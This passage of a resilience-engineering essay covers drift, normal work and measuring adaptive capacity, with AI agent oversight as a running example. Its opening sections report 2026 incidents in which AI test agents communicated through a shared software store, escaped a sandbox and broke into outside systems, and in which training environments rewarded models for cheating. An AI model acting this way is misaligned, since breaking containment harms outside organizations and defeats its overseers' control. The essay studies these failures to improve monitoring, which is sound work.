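| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

OpenAI detected a problem eleven days after the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after the first observation in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

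OpenAI had designed the environment to keep each agent separate, but many agents shared a login to the same software store. The environment's designers treated the store as a safe way to supply software without direct internet access and evidently hadn't considered that agents could use it to reach one another.

The June 27 decision looks most like normalization of deviance, because responders knew that agents were using the store in ways nobody intended, and the test continued. But one decision isn't a trend, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff had a rule that required them to stop. The decision to resume on July 7 fits less well. Responders had made repairs, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand how important the agents' communication was, so they hadn't come to accept a known danger. The agents then got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in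 the store's software, which is an ordinary security failure.

A tolerated problem can also affect the next version of an AI system in a way that has no parallel in aircraft maintenance. OpenAI reports that the internal model behind most of the attack had been in training while the unauthorized channel and internet access were available. This timing doesn't prove that the model learned its later behavior there, but if it did, an unrepaired flaw in the training environment shaped how the model behaved.

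On July 20 OpenAI blocked the security test. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. It also removed the software store from the research environment and began to centralize its incident response. Its new security plan calls for several independent controls, so that agents can't get out by defeating just one.

### Anthropic's open connection

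OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to systems at three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built it, and neither company had checked the connection.

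Anthropic found the three incidents on July 24, about three months after the earliest one in April. Its search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. The tests therefore seemed to have a clean record for months, because nobody had counted the failures.

Checking a few runs would hardly have helped. In the first search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of including any of them. A simple test of the connection before each evaluation would have been much more effective.

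The open connection was a misconfiguration rather than drift, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that staff once checked such connections and gradually stopped. The company first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real or for pursuing their task recklessly. Neither fault requires a gradual change in the organization.

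Anthropic's training program provides better evidence of drift. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring, staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them. Some of these environments rewarded models for cheating. Automated monitors flagged some of the flawed ones, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. Rasmussen would expect faster output to weaken a safeguard, though the wrongly dismissed flags may have been simple mistakes rather than drift.

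Anthropic noticed the strain before it found any of the break-ins. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those environments. It suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents but hasn't established this. In July it stopped all its cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it added monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

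### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Anyone who works backward from an accident will find small steps that seem to lead to it. Airlines often extend maintenance intervals on good evidence, and most extensions never contribute to a crash. A researcher who studies only the crashes will therefore overestimate how strongly an extension predicts one. It is also unclear how far back an analysis should go. A commenter on the newsletter ccrm90 had studied the French labor movement and kept having to go further into the past for relevant history. The commenter asked what rule an analyst of disasters should use to decide when to stop.

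This is a strong objection to using drift as a complete explanation, but people may still have been able to see the drift as it happened. Alaska's maintenance schedules recorded each longer interval. Mechanics could have plotted the thread's wear against its limit of 0.040 inches. Rasmussen recommends making such boundaries visible, so that people know how close they are and can practice working near them.

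Even a visible limit may not be enough to prevent drift. At the plane's last wear check, in 1997, the reading was exactly at the limit of 0.040 inches. The rules didn't say clearly what to do, a later check measured less wear, and the airline released the plane without replacing the part. An indicator is more useful if people agree beforehand which reading will stop the work.

Dekker doubts that incident reports can provide the warning. In very safe industries, he argues, accidents grow out of normal work that nobody thinks worth reporting. But AI testing isn't yet that safe. OpenAI had several incidents before the break-in, and its staff investigated at least two of them, so the problem was what people did with the information.

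The 2026 reports suggest indicators that an AI developer could track: how long it has been since someone checked that a test environment was sealed, how many alerts staff close without stopping anything, and how far vetting lags behind the production of new environments. These indicators are plausible, but the incidents in the reports can't validate them because the indicators were drawn from those same incidents.

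Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, compare how well different theories explain drift, the gradual erosion of safety margins. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which Rasmussen's assumptions produce the drift he predicted. The simulation does not show that a manager in a real company could detect drift in time.

To test an indicator in advance, researchers would have to choose it and set a threshold before they knew the outcome. Serious accidents may be too rare for this, but smaller failures are common enough. Anthropic's review after the incidents found misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without harming outside systems. A developer could record how many alerts each team dismisses this month, then check whether the teams that dismiss the most have more misconfigurations next month.

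## Learning from normal work when AI does the work

Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by reviewing records of tests that had seemed uneventful. Resilience engineers study uneventful work partly to find hidden trouble like this and partly to learn what usually prevents it. People who don't know how a job normally goes will also miss early signs that it is going wrong. In an O'Reilly interview, Woods says that NASA's mission control, in its heyday, treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until someone proved otherwise.

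Another reason to learn from normal work is that very safe industries have too few accidents to learn from. With one fatal accident per 10 million flights, accident statistics can take up to six years to show whether a safety measure worked, according to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019).

### Three ways to study ordinary work

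In a *line operations safety audit* (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Flight Safety Foundation (2005) traces the method to researchers at the University of Texas, who watched 480 Delta Air Lines flights in a study that began in 1994. The observer records the crew's errors, threats such as bad weather, and how the crew handled both. The airline gets a report on its strengths and weaknesses and can use it to change training or procedures.

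*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group's report for the FAA, drew on audits of 9,155 flights. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned. Observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 percent of the flights in the audit archive, according to a separate Flight Safety Foundation article, so crews evidently don't hide everything from observers.

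Flights with none of these departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5, although all of them faced about the same number of threats. Careless crews may simply break more rules and make more errors, but the figures are a reason not to assume that most of the departures were skillful adjustments.

*Learning teams* rely on workers' own accounts. A facilitator gathers a few people who do a job and asks them how it really goes, what makes it difficult, and what they do about it. The group usually takes a break before meeting again to suggest changes, so that nobody rushes to a solution. The facilitator can record only what people are willing to say, so trust is essential. Learning teams are popular in Human and Organizational Performance, one of the movements that Cooper criticized for lacking evidence.

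Software engineers tried a third approach at a workshop in New York in March 2017, described in SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*. Teams from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX each presented an anomaly they had dealt with before it became a full outage. The other teams questioned them, and researchers from Ohio State University looked for common patterns. The evidence included logs, chat messages and the engineers' recollections.

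In one case, engineers wanted to set up a single test server, but an automatic tool began installing the same new software on several hundred others. The new version wouldn't start, and the site slowed as servers failed. It stayed up because the update software on a few servers was broken, so they kept running the old version. An auditor checking that every server was correctly configured would have had those few repaired, and the site might have gone down completely.

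The workshop mainly changed how the engineers understood their systems, and it produced six themes for further work, including the effort needed to coordinate people during an anomaly. It didn't test whether companies that hold such discussions have fewer outages. SNAFUcatchers also claim that all such platforms would stop working within a year without engineers' continuous effort, which sounds plausible, but three cases can't show it. The cases were also closer to near misses than to normal work, since each company chose an anomaly worth presenting.

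### How often do pilots save the day?

To find out what pilots contribute when nothing goes wrong, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each about a specific unplanned event. The pilots described habits that flight recorders would hardly capture, such as listening for stress in another crew's voices. The industry had no systematic way to collect this knowledge, and people in the study saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job rather than something to report.

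The team also used the statistic that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20 percent of flights. It is the basis for a much more dramatic figure in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from a pilots' union. It says pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time a human error contributes to an accident. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, sets out the arithmetic, using 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents worldwide from 2007 to 2016:

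```
Accidents involving human error:    388 × 0.80          ≈ 310
Other flights with a malfunction:   243,999,612 × 0.20  ≈ 48,800,000
Ratio:                              48,800,000 ÷ 310    ≈ 157,000
```

Holbrook calls this a thought experiment and ALPA calls it a thought exercise, but BALPA, the British pilots' union, repeats the figure as an estimate from a NASA study. Later sources also describe the 20 percent in stronger terms. In the report for the FAA, observers noted malfunctions as a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. The NASA team describes these as malfunctions that required the crew to intervene, and ALPA says pilots intervened to keep the flights safe.

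Many of those malfunctions would probably not have caused an accident even if the crew had ignored them. If one in 1,000 would have, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each accident involving human error. If only one in a million would have, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 accidents involving human error. We can't determine from the audits which rate is closer to the truth.

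The comparison is also lopsided because it includes every malfunction that pilots handled but only the errors that ended in an accident. If crews deliberately departed from procedure on 49 percent of flights, as in the audit archive, they did so on about 120 million flights over the same ten years, more than twice the number with malfunctions. But BALPA points out that counting only aircraft malfunctions leaves out everything pilots do about weather, traffic and other people's mistakes.

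The ratio therefore shouldn't be used to decide how many pilots a plane needs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) use the same figures to argue, more cautiously, that designers who have data only on human failure may remove an ability they have never studied. This risk would be a good reason to watch ordinary flights even if the true ratio were ten to one.

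### An agent's ordinary day

Normal work is harder to define for an AI agent than for a pilot, whose ordinary flights are much alike from month to month. An agent's successful runs may come from two different models with different permissions and instructions, so grouping them could hide a large change. A run may also count as successful only because the agent finished and nobody complained.

The study should also cover the work people do around the agent. Suppose a company uses an agent to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The log records that the agent matched 98 percent of invoices to the right order, but not that a clerk spends every Friday afternoon removing duplicate suppliers from the list the agent uses. If the company cuts the clerk's job because the agent is doing so well, duplicates may build up and the agent may make more mistakes.

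A researcher who studies an agent has some advantages over one who studies a person, but not on every point:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the record | Patchy, because much of the work leaves no trace | Can include every command and message, but little from outside the software |
| Access to reasons | Can explain afterwards, often incompletely | Often produces written reasons before acting, which may not be what drove the action |
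| Memory of earlier cases | Years of experience, with striking cases remembered best | Often limited to training and any notes the company supplies, although the company can search old logs |
| Willingness to disclose | May fear blame or think an adjustment too ordinary to mention | Has no job to lose, but training may have rewarded reports that sound successful |
| Whether a lesson reaches others | Spreads through conversation and training, often slowly | A changed instruction can reach every copy at once, even if the lesson is wrong |

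Keeping a fuller record can interfere with the work being recorded. At one of the companies in the 2017 workshop, a program recorded every command that engineers typed, for auditors and for later reviews. When the logging system jammed, the recorder delayed each command, so even simple ones took minutes and the problem became harder to fix.

Spreading a lesson quickly is useful only if someone has tested it. In one of the NASA team's examples, a crew hit a bird and reported it over a shared radio frequency, which immediately helped the plane behind. Each pilot who heard the warning could judge whether it applied to them. But if a company responds to one fraud by telling all its agents to reject invoices without an order number, they may also reject legitimate bills, such as the one for electricity.

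### Testing an agent's stated reasons

SNAFUcatchers note that experts are usually much better at solving problems than at accurately describing how they solved them. Researchers therefore compare what people say with what they did. An agent's written reasoning also needs to be compared with its actions, because the agent may log a sensible explanation just before an action it would have taken without that reasoning.

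A tester can restore the situation an AI agent faced, change one detail, and run the agent again. This is nearly impossible with people, because they would remember the first attempt.

Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill of $4,040 for an order of $4,000. Its stated reason is that the difference is within the company's 2 percent tolerance. The tester makes a copy of the system in which no real money can move, raises the bill to $4,400, and runs the agent 50 times. The agent still pays 48 times, so the tolerance probably wasn't why it paid the original bill. The tester then notices that the supplier had marked the bill "urgent", removes that word, and finds that the agent pays only 5 times in 50 runs. The company has learned that marking a bill "urgent" can get the agent to overpay, which the agent's explanation left out and a dishonest supplier could exploit.

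This test shows only what happens when those details change, so it can miss other influences on the agent. A tester who never thought of the word "urgent" would not have tried removing it. But the test is more useful than another paragraph of explanation for deciding whether to trust the agent with larger bills.

### What large collections of records can show

Aviation researchers' long experience with huge collections of records suggests what to expect from agent logs. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 percent fully followed the published arrival route, even with an allowance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. The records couldn't show why. Pilots may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, or the routes may have been badly designed. The code review records used by He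 and colleagues had the same limitation, since they couldn't show which approvals followed a careful reading.

Records are better for answering narrow questions, such as whether an agent ever broke into a real system. But Anthropic's first search of its test runs found only three of the four incidents now known, and there may be others. Even a search of every run can miss incidents that its method doesn't recognize.

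A smaller NASA analysis is closer to what a company would need to study success. Researchers took 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet, and used software to find which earlier patterns predicted the excess speed. They then looked for flights that showed the warning pattern but didn't end up too fast, and found pilots who had slowed down in time. A company could similarly look for agent runs that resembled failures halfway through and then recovered.

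### A reading plan for 10,000 successful runs

Suppose the invoice agent has completed 10,000 runs that everyone counts as successful. Reading one carefully takes 15 minutes, so reading them all would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The company decides to spend 100 hours, enough to read 400 runs.

Simple software first flags any run in which the agent met an error, tried the same step repeatedly, asked for access it didn't have, or changed something outside the request. It flags 600 runs. The readers then divide their time like this:

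| Runs to read | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from the 600 flagged runs | 120 | Trouble is most likely here |
| Chosen at random from the other 9,400 | 200 | To find out what the flags miss |
| From the first days after a model update or an outage | 40 | Old habits may no longer work |
| Followed by a call to whoever used the result | 40 | Someone may have quietly corrected it |

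The readers look for four things in particular. The first is a *near miss*, such as a duplicate payment that the bank's own check stopped. The second is a *workaround*, such as taking an order number from an email because the ordering system was down. The third is an *unrequested repair*, such as a correction to a supplier's bank details that nobody asked for, which could help or could send money to a thief. The fourth is *success for the wrong reason*, such as an invoice matched to the right order only because just one order was open that day.

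Suppose the readers find at least one of these in 30 of the 120 flagged runs and 2 of the 200 others. That suggests about 150 such runs among all those flagged (25 percent of 600) and about 94 among the rest (1 percent of 9,400). A company that read only flagged runs would miss almost 40 percent of them. The estimate of 94 is rough, because finding 2 in 200 is compatible with anything from about 11 to 335 such runs among the 9,400.

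The plan is poor at finding very rare events. If ten of the unflagged runs contained a serious mistake, the random sample would have about a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. For harm that it can't tolerate, the company needs a check on every run, such as a limit on payments to new bank accounts.

Readers also have to judge what the agent did separately from how it turned out. Aviation shows how hard this is. In the audits behind the report for the FAA, 87 percent of unstabilized approaches, in which the plane isn't properly settled on its speed and path, ended in a landing within all limits. Another 10 percent landed safely but exceeded some limit. The crew broke off the landing in only 3 percent, and 98 percent of those crews exceeded a limit while doing so. Scoring pilots by exceeded limits would make continuing a bad approach look like the better choice.

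An agent can look good in the same way if it pays a suspicious invoice that turns out to be genuine. The run counts as a success, whereas stopping to ask would have delayed the payment and annoyed the supplier.

Reading only successful runs can also mislead. Holbrook and colleagues argue for studying success by citing Abraham Wald, who saw in the Second World War that the bullet holes on returning bombers showed where a plane could be hit and survive. But Wald had the opposite problem from theirs, because he could examine only the planes that came home. The invoice company should read some failed runs as well. If the agent double-checks the supplier's name in 30 percent of successful runs and 30 percent of failed ones, that check does little to explain the successes.

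The company's changes depend on what the readers find. It might add a backup for the ordering system, remove the agent's permission to edit bank details, or pay the clerk properly for those Friday afternoons. Some findings should lead to no change. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) observed in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* that pilots find it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to divert. If the agent already stops and asks for help at a sensible point, it is useful to know this and to check it again after the next update.

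### Too much to read, and who should read it

The invoice agent might complete another 10,000 runs in only a few weeks, and a large company may have hundreds of agents. Sampling keeps the reading manageable, because the company can use 400 runs to estimate how common a workaround is almost as precisely among a million runs as among 10,000. But people will read a shrinking share of the work and will miss the rarest problems.

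AI could read the rest, since it can certainly cover more runs than people can. People in aviation have wanted something like this for a while. NASA's incident reporting system received an average of 1,964 reports a week in 2019, and Holbrook and colleagues hoped that software would eventually help with written accounts. But an AI reader built on the same model as the agent may rate the same bad decision as reasonable.

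A company can roughly estimate how many problems both kinds of reader miss by having them review the same runs independently. Suppose the AI reader finds 24 problems and the human reader finds 20, with 16 on both lists. The AI reader caught 16 of the human's 20, or 80 percent. If it catches 80 percent of all problems, there are about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 in total. Together the readers found 28, so both missed about 2.

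Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent, which the objection disputes. If some problems are invisible to both readers, the true number is higher than the estimate, and nobody could tell from the two lists. Planting problems of known kinds helps, but only with kinds that somebody has thought of. The calls to people who used the results help because they add information that neither reader had.

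Better records can also make staff less candid. An agent's log includes what people typed to it, such as impatient corrections, questions they were embarrassed to ask a colleague, and instructions to skip a step because a customer was waiting. These entries are excellent material for studying normal work, but a manager could also use them to find someone to blame. Once staff suspect that, they will give the awkward instructions by phone or fix the agent's mistakes without mentioning them.

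Aviation has dealt with this by removing identifying details. The American system for sharing flight safety data often removes the airline and the time of the flight, which protects people from punishment but also prevents researchers from linking a pilot's report to the flight's recorded data. A company could keep the times and replace staff names with codes, but in a team of four, everyone will know who worked which shift. It would help more if the people who read the logs had no part in evaluating staff, and if the company said beforehand which few acts, such as theft, it would still punish.

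The agent doesn't need this protection, so the company can record everything it does. When a log covers both the agent and staff, the company has to choose between recording everything staff do and getting honest explanations from them of why they do it.

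## Measuring and building adaptive capacity

A company that reads 400 of its agent's runs learns how the agent and the staff deal with ordinary trouble, but not how much more trouble they could handle. Woods proposes measuring the *risk of saturation*, which compares a unit's remaining capacity for maneuver with what it needs for current and upcoming demands. For example, ten free beds give a hospital a comfortable margin on a quiet Tuesday, but not an hour before 50,000 people leave a nearby football stadium.

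Beds are easy to count, but someone has to forecast the demands, and no forecast includes the surprises that resilience engineers worry about most. A small margin between capacity and forecast demand is therefore a good warning, while a large one shows only that the unit is ready for the demands someone anticipated.

### Hollnagel's four potentials

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid rates an organization's abilities instead of its margin. *RAG*, the chapter that describes the grid's first version, argues that counting accidents can't measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does, not something it has. The grid covers four potentials: to respond to events, monitor short-term developments, learn from the past, and anticipate long-term threats and opportunities. A later chapter, also titled *RAG*, adds that managers can influence resilience only indirectly, through these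 potentials, and that an organization may fail to use them when it needs to.

Assessors write questions about each potential, and staff rate the answers, often on a five-point scale. Each organization has to rewrite Hollnagel's questions, because he doesn't intend them to be used as they are. The questions below are invented examples for a team that uses an AI agent to help pay suppliers.

| Potential | Sample question | Evidence for a high rating |
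|---|---|---|
| Respond | If the agent stops at noon on the last day of the month, who can pay urgent invoices by hand, and how many an hour? | A timed drill in the past three months |
| Monitor | What would show that the agent's work is getting worse before a supplier complains? | A weekly count of corrected payments, and someone who reads it |
| Learn | What did the team change after it last corrected the agent, and did the change help? | Two recent changes, with results |
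| Anticipate | What will the team do when the developer replaces the model? | A set of old invoices ready to run through the new one |

Without the evidence column, the grid mostly records what people believe about themselves. Researchers who used it at a nuclear power plant found operators who believed written procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on anything else. The researchers had to rewrite the questionnaire around anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. Woods's theory predicts that units misjudge their own capacity, so a survey of their opinions will reproduce the mistake.

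Summarizing the ratings causes further problems. In his slides, Hollnagel (2010) says that a system that lacks any one of the abilities isn't resilient, even if it excels at others. A team rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same average as a team rated 4 on everything, but by his rule it is much less resilient. Assessors usually show the ratings on a radar chart, with one axis for each potential, which can also mislead because the area of the shape depends on the order of the axes. If two potentials rate 5 and two rate 1, the shape covers 18 square units when the high ratings are next to each other and 10 when they are opposite, even though the organization is the same.

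### Stress, strain and recovery

Woods and John Wreathall borrowed a different measure from materials engineering in 2008. An engineer pulls on a metal bar with increasing force, called stress, and records how far the bar stretches, called strain. At first the bar stretches in proportion to the force. Then it stretches more for each added unit of force, and eventually it breaks. In an organization, stress is the demand on it, and strain is how far people have to stretch to keep up.

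Suppose an emergency department can handle 10 arrivals an hour with its usual staff and routines. Between 10 and 14, the nurse in charge starts treating patients and some people wait in the corridor. Between 14 and 18, the department borrows staff from other wards. Beyond 18, the queue grows whatever anyone does. A chart of demand against response would bend at 10 and again at 14. The department could find both bends by studying busy Fridays, without waiting for a disaster, and then see how close it was to relying on other wards.

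Siegel and Schraagen (2014) turned the model into a measurement at a Dutch rail control post. They call the system's reaction to a cluster of outside events *stretch*. They measured it both subjectively and objectively, and used the ratio of the two to look for weak signals that the post was losing resilience. For example, if controllers report much more strain than usual while the objective reaction is normal, they may be keeping the trains running by working at their limit.

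Unlike a metal bar, a hospital faces many kinds of load. A ward that copes well with extra patients may cope badly when its computers fail, so it needs a separate curve for each kind of load. Automation can also hide the bend in the curve, as the autopilot hid the failing engine. A team that relies on an AI agent should therefore record how many attempts each step takes, as well as whether the work arrives on time.

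Engineers more often draw a *recovery curve*, which shows how far performance fell after a disruption and how long it took to return. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) say in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* that engineers measure resilience by this return but have no unified way of doing so. A single curve is a poor guide to how a system will handle the next disruption. For example, two hospitals might both fall to 60 percent of normal service after a bus crash and recover in four hours. The first might do so by calling in two of its ten reserve nurses, and the second by keeping its exhausted day shift on through the evening, with nobody left to call. Their curves would be identical, but another crash that night would overwhelm only the second hospital.

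The curve also misses a team that acts early enough to prevent any dip, and it penalizes a hospital that permanently adopts a better way of working. Paglioni and colleagues similarly argue that the usual approach concentrates on returning to a single stable state and neglects systems that adapt by moving to a new one. Curves from several different events would be more useful, especially with a record of what each recovery used up.

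### A flight controller with a measured reserve

The most formal attempt to measure adaptive capacity comes from flight control. In *Resilient Flight Control* (2021), Farjadian, Thomsen and colleagues including Woods designed a controller that a pilot and an autopilot share, and tested it on a simulated F-16 with damaged actuators, the devices that move the plane's control surfaces. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* explains the equations and reports trials with people.

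In these equations, capacity for maneuver is the part of an actuator's range that the plane isn't using:

```
spare share = 1 − |current command| / maximum command
```

If an actuator's limit is 3 and the current command is 2.4, the spare share is 0.2. At each moment, the calculation uses the smallest spare share of any actuator, because a plane whose elevator has reached its limit can't make up for it with unused rudder. It then squares these values, averages the squares over the period after the failure and takes the square root. Finally, it divides the result by the reserve the designers wanted.

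Squaring gives large values extra weight, which is awkward for a safety measure. A plane that always has 0.5 of its control to spare scores 0.5 before the final division. A plane that has 0.8 to spare half the time and nothing to spare the other half scores about 0.57, although it repeatedly has no control left in reserve.

In an earlier version of the controller, from 2016, the autopilot flies until something breaks, then hands the plane over completely to a person. The handover happens when the capacity measure's smoothed rate of change is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. In the main trial, 15 people, mostly students, used a laptop and a joystick to keep a dot inside a moving circle after the simulated plane suddenly became sluggish. A sound signaled when to take over.

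| Who flew after the failure | Delay before the alert | Tracking error | Jump in error at handover | Capacity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | – | 478 | – | 8.92 |
| Person, alerted at once | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Person, alerted by the capacity rule | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |
| Person, alerted late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |

People alerted by the rule had the smoothest handover and made 27 percent less error than the autopilot alone, but not significantly less than people alerted immediately. In a second trial with a milder failure, the three participants had equally rough handovers no matter when the alert came. The computer worked out when to sound the alert, so the trials don't show that pilots can sense a shrinking reserve themselves.

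The autopilot kept the most spare capacity and flew worst. *Shared Control* explains that the autopilot failed to use its actuators effectively against the problem. Spare capacity is therefore good only if the system would use it when needed. The scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula can't produce a value above about 1.3 with these settings. They were presumably rescaled, so only their order means much.

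In the 2021 design, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supervises. The top quarter of each actuator's range serves as a buffer. When the autopilot wants to enter it, a number set by the pilot, μ, determines how far it may go:

```
command sent = (command wanted + μ × start of buffer) / (1 + μ)
```

With a limit of 3, the buffer starts at 2.25. If the autopilot commands 2.85 and μ is 0, the command is unchanged and leaves 5 percent of the range unused. If μ is 5, the command is reduced to 2.35 and leaves about 22 percent unused. The reduced command makes the plane follow its planned path less closely, which the designers call *graceful command degradation*. The pilot has to judge how much accuracy to give up to be ready for another failure. The pilot can also estimate how badly the actuators are damaged, which helps the autopilot adjust.

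*Resilient Flight Control* reports that the design worked in simulation "under suitable inputs from the pilot." The later trial tested whether people could supply those inputs. Ten participants faced two failures in a row, which left the actuators with 20 and then 15 percent of their normal effect. When the participants chose μ, the plane had a capacity score of 1.16, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. It also lost much less accuracy than it did under an autopilot with μ fixed at 50.

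This is weaker support for human supervision than it appears. The screen showed the severity of each failure in color, and the trainers had taught participants the best μ for each severity, so a short program could probably have looked up the same values. The autopilot with a fixed setting was also easy to outperform, because the participants chose values between 1 and 20. The computer supplied the damage estimates, so nobody tested whether a person could make them. The participants were good at applying what they had learned to failures the designers had chosen, which is closer to robustness than to graceful extensibility.

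The equations show that a measure needs a limit and a demand expressed in the same units. Engineers know the limit of an aircraft's elevator before takeoff, and the commands sent to it use the same units. A payments team doesn't know in advance how many unusual invoices it can handle. It has to find out by experiment, and the limit will change when an experienced clerk leaves.

### What practitioners do, and what it costs

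Most organizations build adaptive capacity without equations. They often start by keeping people in reserve, as fire commanders do when they hold back a crew, which leaves fewer people to fight the present fire. In the invented robotaxi blackout, 70 helpers fell behind by 1,470 requests an hour. If 80 more helpers started after half an hour, 735 requests would be waiting, and all 150 helpers would clear the queue in about 47 minutes. The company would have to pay those 80 people to stay on call and keep their skills fresh through hundreds of evenings when nothing happened.

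Reserve staff can't do much without authority to depart from the plan. Researchers observed a busy inner-city emergency department, then simulated it, and found that improvised adaptations kept the department out of vicious cycles that could have pushed it into crisis. Some improvisations will be mistakes, and a manager who grants this authority has to support a nurse whose sensible decision turns out badly.

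Agreements with neighboring teams make help depend less on goodwill. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied how an emergency department deals with other hospital units, each of which partly controls its own margin of maneuver. A ward may sensibly save its last bed for its own emergencies, but the admitted patient who needs that bed then takes up space in the emergency department. The two units could agree that the ward will give up the bed once the emergency department has fewer than three places left. The ward then risks having no bed for its next emergency, so the agreement should include help for the ward too.

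Early signals of saturation help staff decide when to use these arrangements, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a department is overloaded on 4 days a year. Its warning signal catches 3 of them but also goes off on 5 percent of the other 361 days, or about 18 days, so only 3 of its 21 alarms are genuine. The department may accept this if staff respond to an alarm by phoning to see who is free, but if they have to cancel operations, they will soon start ignoring the alarms.

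Woods describes teams at software companies that "embrace" small failures, even during important periods, to learn how their systems and staff behave near the limit. They hold a review without blame soon afterwards. A team that relies on an AI agent could practice in a similar way by switching the agent off for an hour and watching who can still do the work. Service would be slower for that hour and a customer might be annoyed, but the team would get better evidence of how it copes without the agent than any questionnaire could provide.

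### Evidence on outcomes

The studies of rail controllers and hospital units and the joystick trials don't show whether organizations that take these steps have fewer disasters, because none of them measured accidents, injuries or deaths. The rail and hospital studies examined how people cope. The joystick trials tested whether a particular arrangement changed how closely a simulated plane followed a command. Cooper's complaint that Safety-II lacked evidence on such outcomes was about whole movements, not particular measures such as a reserve roster.

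Inconsistent definitions also make it hard for reviewers to combine results. Paglioni and colleagues quote five definitions of engineering resilience. Under one, a resilient system quickly resumes normal operation with little loss of performance. Another includes preventing the disruption. A hospital could improve under one definition and not the other, so reviewers would learn little from counting successful studies.

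A missing result is not a negative one, since it may only mean that nobody has run a good trial. Such trials are difficult when disasters are rare. Suppose an emergency department has a serious collapse once every five years on average, and an agreement with its neighbors halves that rate. If researchers follow 20 departments with agreements and 20 without for a year, they should expect about two collapses in the first group and four in the second. But about 27 percent of the time, the departments with agreements would have at least as many collapses as the others by chance, even though the agreements work.

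Researchers could learn faster by measuring things that happen often, such as how long a unit waits for help on a busy night. They could also give some teams, chosen at random, a reserve roster or a practice session, and then give every team the same unannounced exercise, much as joint activity testing does with people and AI. If many trials found no improvement in the teams with extra resources, that would be evidence that the resources had failed to help. An improvement would show only that the teams handled the exercise better, and researchers would still have to check whether this carried over to real emergencies.

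### When the score becomes a target

Resilience engineers have long criticized managers who confuse paperwork with safety, and a resilience score is open to the same criticism. Once a manager's bonus depends on the grid, staff will learn which answers earn a 5. The team will hold its quarterly drill on a quiet morning with the one clerk who remembers how to pay invoices by hand, so the drill won't show whether the team could cope on a busy day or without that clerk.

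English hospitals had a target of treating and then admitting or discharging 95 percent of emergency patients within four hours, and could face financial penalties for missing it. The target drew attention to long waits, which matter to patients, but it also gave managers a reason to prioritize someone who had waited three hours and fifty minutes over a sicker person who had just arrived. A target for spare capacity would have similar problems, since a ward can keep 20 percent of its beds free by turning patients away. Similarly, the idle autopilot had the best capacity score because it was doing no work.

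Reducing resilience to one number also hides the choices behind that number. In the power grid example from Eisenberg and Alderson, a utility that counts any blackout above 10 megawatt-hours as a failure should fix the frequent, moderate ones. If it raises the threshold to 20, it should fix the rare, severe ones, even though the grid hasn't changed. A manager can therefore get the answer they want by choosing the threshold.

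These are good reasons to keep such scores out of bonuses and league tables. Hollnagel designed the grid to help an organization manage its potentials, not to compare it with others, and a later *RAG* chapter calls the result a snapshot. A team has little to gain by inflating its ratings if it uses them only to decide what to practice next.

Measuring nothing would be worse, because managers can easily cut a reserve that appears in no report. The safest compromise is probably a few requirements that are hard to fake. For example, a company could require that any two people on the payments team, chosen at random on the day, can pay 30 invoices in an hour with the agent switched off. This is still a compliance requirement, but meeting it takes the skill the company wants to keep. The team will get better at that particular exercise, so whoever runs it should change the problem each time.
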